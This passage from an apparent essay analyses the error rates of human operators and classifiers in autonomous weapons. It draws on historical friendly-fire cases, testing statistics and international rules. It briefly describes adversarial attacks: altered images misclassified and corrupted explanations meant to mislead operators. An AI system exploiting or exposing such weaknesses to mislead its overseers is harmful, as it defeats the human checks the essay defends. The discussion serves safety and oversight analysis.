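The advantage of pairing a person with a machine can disappear when one partner is much less accurate. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate type of network in the study, did not always beat pairing two people. An army would therefore need to know how accurate the machine is in current conditions, not only in those of its last test.

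The people in the study gave their own answers, and a formula did the combining. Operators often see the machine's label first. Suppose the operator and the machine each make mistakes on 10% of images, independently. Both are wrong on

10% × 10% = 1%

of images. Now suppose the operator simply accepts half of the machine's answers and judges the other half independently. When the machine is wrong, the operator goes along with it half the time, and makes a separate mistake on a tenth of the rest. Both are then wrong on

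10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

The two disagree on 18% of images in the first case but only 9% in the second, which a commander could easily mistake for better teamwork.

The true figure can also be below 1%. This happens if the machine fails mostly on images that people find easy, such as the bus with a printed roof, because an operator who looks carefully will catch nearly all its mistakes. If the machine and the operator are both fooled by the same inflatable tanks, the figure could approach 10% even with a careful operator.

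### A person as the last check

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, base much of their case for human control on the difference between human and machine errors. The title refers to an experiment in which a network classified slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. They argue that no operator would make that mistake, so a person can act as a fail-safe by stopping the weapon when the machine goes wrong.

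Their argument holds for an operator who sees the bus, but not for one who sees only a label and a percentage and so has nothing to check. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want operators to know what data the machine is using and why it recommends an attack. But they warn that attackers can corrupt the explanation. In one experiment they describe, the machine still labeled a slightly altered picture of a truck correctly, but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it. The raw image is harder to corrupt in a way that misleads a person, so the operator should have it as well as any explanation.

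During the Kosovo war, a check by an aircrew kept a guided weapon from hitting a church. As Scharre recounts, on 17 April 1999 an American F-15E crew launched the weapon at coordinates that headquarters had supplied for a Serbian radar. The weapon carried an infrared camera, and one of the crew steered it from the aircraft. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steering the weapon deliberately crashed it in an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

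The crew had a live picture of the target, about nine seconds to make sense of it, and a way to turn the weapon aside. They also judged the picture for themselves instead of assuming the coordinates were right. No classifier was involved, so this was a safeguard against false context, but a check on an alien error needs the same things. An operator today might not get much more time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and any delay in the video link shortens the time available.

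The check failed in Iraq four years later. On 24 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew. The Patriot's automation had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system for identifying friendly aircraft should have prevented the attack, but it performed badly, as it had in many exercises. The Patriot needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

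The Tornado was supposed to have three layers of protection. If each had failed independently 10% of the time, all three would have failed together once in 1,000 encounters. But an operator who accepts whatever the automation reports is not a separate layer, so the protection would have failed once in 100 encounters. Scharre argues that training and a culture of responsibility have to keep the operator active. Engineers can help by having operators enter their own label before they see the machine's, although this takes time that an air defence crew may not have.

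C-RAM, the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, divides the work between software and people better. The software marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, which it can track more precisely than people can. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Each check can stop a shot that the other would have allowed.

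### When everything fails at once

An error that would be minor in one weapon can be disastrous if every weapon makes it. Scharre calls this a common-mode failure and gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. The plant could cope with an earthquake or the loss of outside power, but the earthquake cut the power and also sent waves more than 40 feet high over the plant's 30-foot walls. The flood disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

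Suppose two fleets each have 100 autonomous drones, and each drone has a 5% chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission. In one fleet, the drones fail independently. In the other, they share a flaw that makes them all attack the wrong target, but only in conditions that occur on 5% of missions, such as a certain kind of snow.

| | Average failures per mission | Chance of more than ten failures | Chance that all 100 fail |
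|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5 | about 1% | practically zero |
| One shared flaw | 5 | 5% | 5% |

Engineers who tested a single drone in randomly chosen conditions would measure the same 5% for both fleets. To tell the fleets apart, they would have to run many drones through the same conditions and check whether they fail together. Real fleets would fall between the two, but drones that run identical software and see the same scene are likely to be closer to the fleet whose drones fail together.

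Limits on a weapon's use are more dependable than buying classifiers from several suppliers, because classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to share mistakes, while limits work whatever the cause of the error. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while the Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both misread the same civilian radar as hostile, the Harpy has far more chances to find it. Requiring approval for each attack also limits the damage, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, people could stop the Patriots and change how they used them.

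Scharre thinks people are naturally protected against mass failure because different people in the same situation reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers would rarely all make the same mistake. The argument is convincing for mistakes of eyesight, but less so when everyone has heard the same false story.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes how the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot replied only that there were two helicopters, and the lead pilot treated this as confirmation. Neither expected friendly aircraft there, because standing orders required other aircraft to stay out until fighters had swept the area. Two trained pilots had looked, but their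 judgments were not independent, because they shared an expectation and one was following the other's lead.

A false report can lead many people in a force to make the same error. Suppose each of 100 gun crews has a 2% chance of firing on a friendly column, and a false warning from headquarters raises that to 40%. About 40 crews would then fire instead of two. That is much worse than independent error but better than a shared software flaw, because the other 60 crews notice something wrong, hesitate or see the column from a better angle. They can also warn the others by radio. On the day of the *Vincennes* disaster, the captain of a nearby frigate had judged the airliner harmless, so the protection that Scharre describes was partly present, but his judgement didn't stop the missiles.

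### Checking what people believe

False context calls for checks on information more than on perception. Analysts need to see where each report originated as well as how many reports there are, because a source is independent only if it could have disagreed.

People can be independent sources too, if nobody tells them the expected answer. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had earlier judged to match, but said that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Only one expert still called it a match. Five people is a tiny sample, but they were experienced, and the prints hadn't changed. An army could show drone video to an analyst who hasn't heard the warning and ask what the driver is doing. In Kabul, such an analyst might have recognized that the driver was loading water.

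Permanently withholding context would be a mistake, because true context can expose a machine's error. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. An analyst who writes down a first impression of the evidence before learning the background can judge the evidence independently and still use the background to catch errors.

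Old records need rechecking because they can become false without anyone making a mistake. If 2% of the buildings on a target list change use each year, only 82% of the entries are still correct after ten years (0.98¹⁰), so a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 180 wrong entries. Checking all 1,000 targets against recent satellite pictures, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours of work, or a little over four hours for 40 analysts. That seems feasible even at the pace of the first day of the war on Iran, and such a check might have saved the school at Minab.

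The wording of the check also matters. An analyst asked to find military targets might mark the school, as several models did in the Vals AI test. It is therefore better to ask what the building is used for than whether it is the target.

### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Engineers must test a weapon again after software changes, including those from machine learning. The people responsible must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive sets no maximum error rate.

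Testers would have to attack the classifier with as much knowledge of it as an enemy might gain, because randomly chosen test images wouldn't meet the requirement on opponents who adapt.

Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. Scharre points out that even an error rate of one in 10,000 could mean hundreds of attacks on friendly forces in a campaign with millions of encounters. Testers who want to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000 need about 30,000 trials without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. After a significant software update, they may have to start again. The trials also have to resemble wartime conditions, because 30,000 successes over dry fields are weak evidence that a system will work over snow.

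In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, made non-binding recommendations to governments on autonomous weapons. As Amoroso and colleagues report, it wants a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people, and to limit the others by type of target, area, duration and situation.

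Much depends on how one reads "effects" and "sufficiently". A weapon that operates for ten minutes in an area with only enemy warships has fairly predictable effects, even if nobody can predict which ship it will mislabel. The same classifier might fail the test if used over a city. Amoroso and colleagues add that an attack can quickly make a predictable weapon unpredictable, so a weapon that passed the test when an army bought it may no longer pass once an enemy has captured one.

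International talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2013, and a conference there in December 2021 ended without a clear mandate to negotiate rules. In November 2023, governments asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The experts have two years to draft them, but governments again left open whether the rules will be binding. The decision therefore doesn't yet require any particular test or level of predictability.

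If the experts require human control, they will also need a way to verify it, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person made the decision. Amoroso and colleagues favour a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers and other experts. Each weapon would automatically record how its operators took part in every attack, and an international body could demand the records if it had good reason to suspect a violation. To show whether the operator's check was real, the records would have to include the picture the operator saw and how many seconds they had to look at it.
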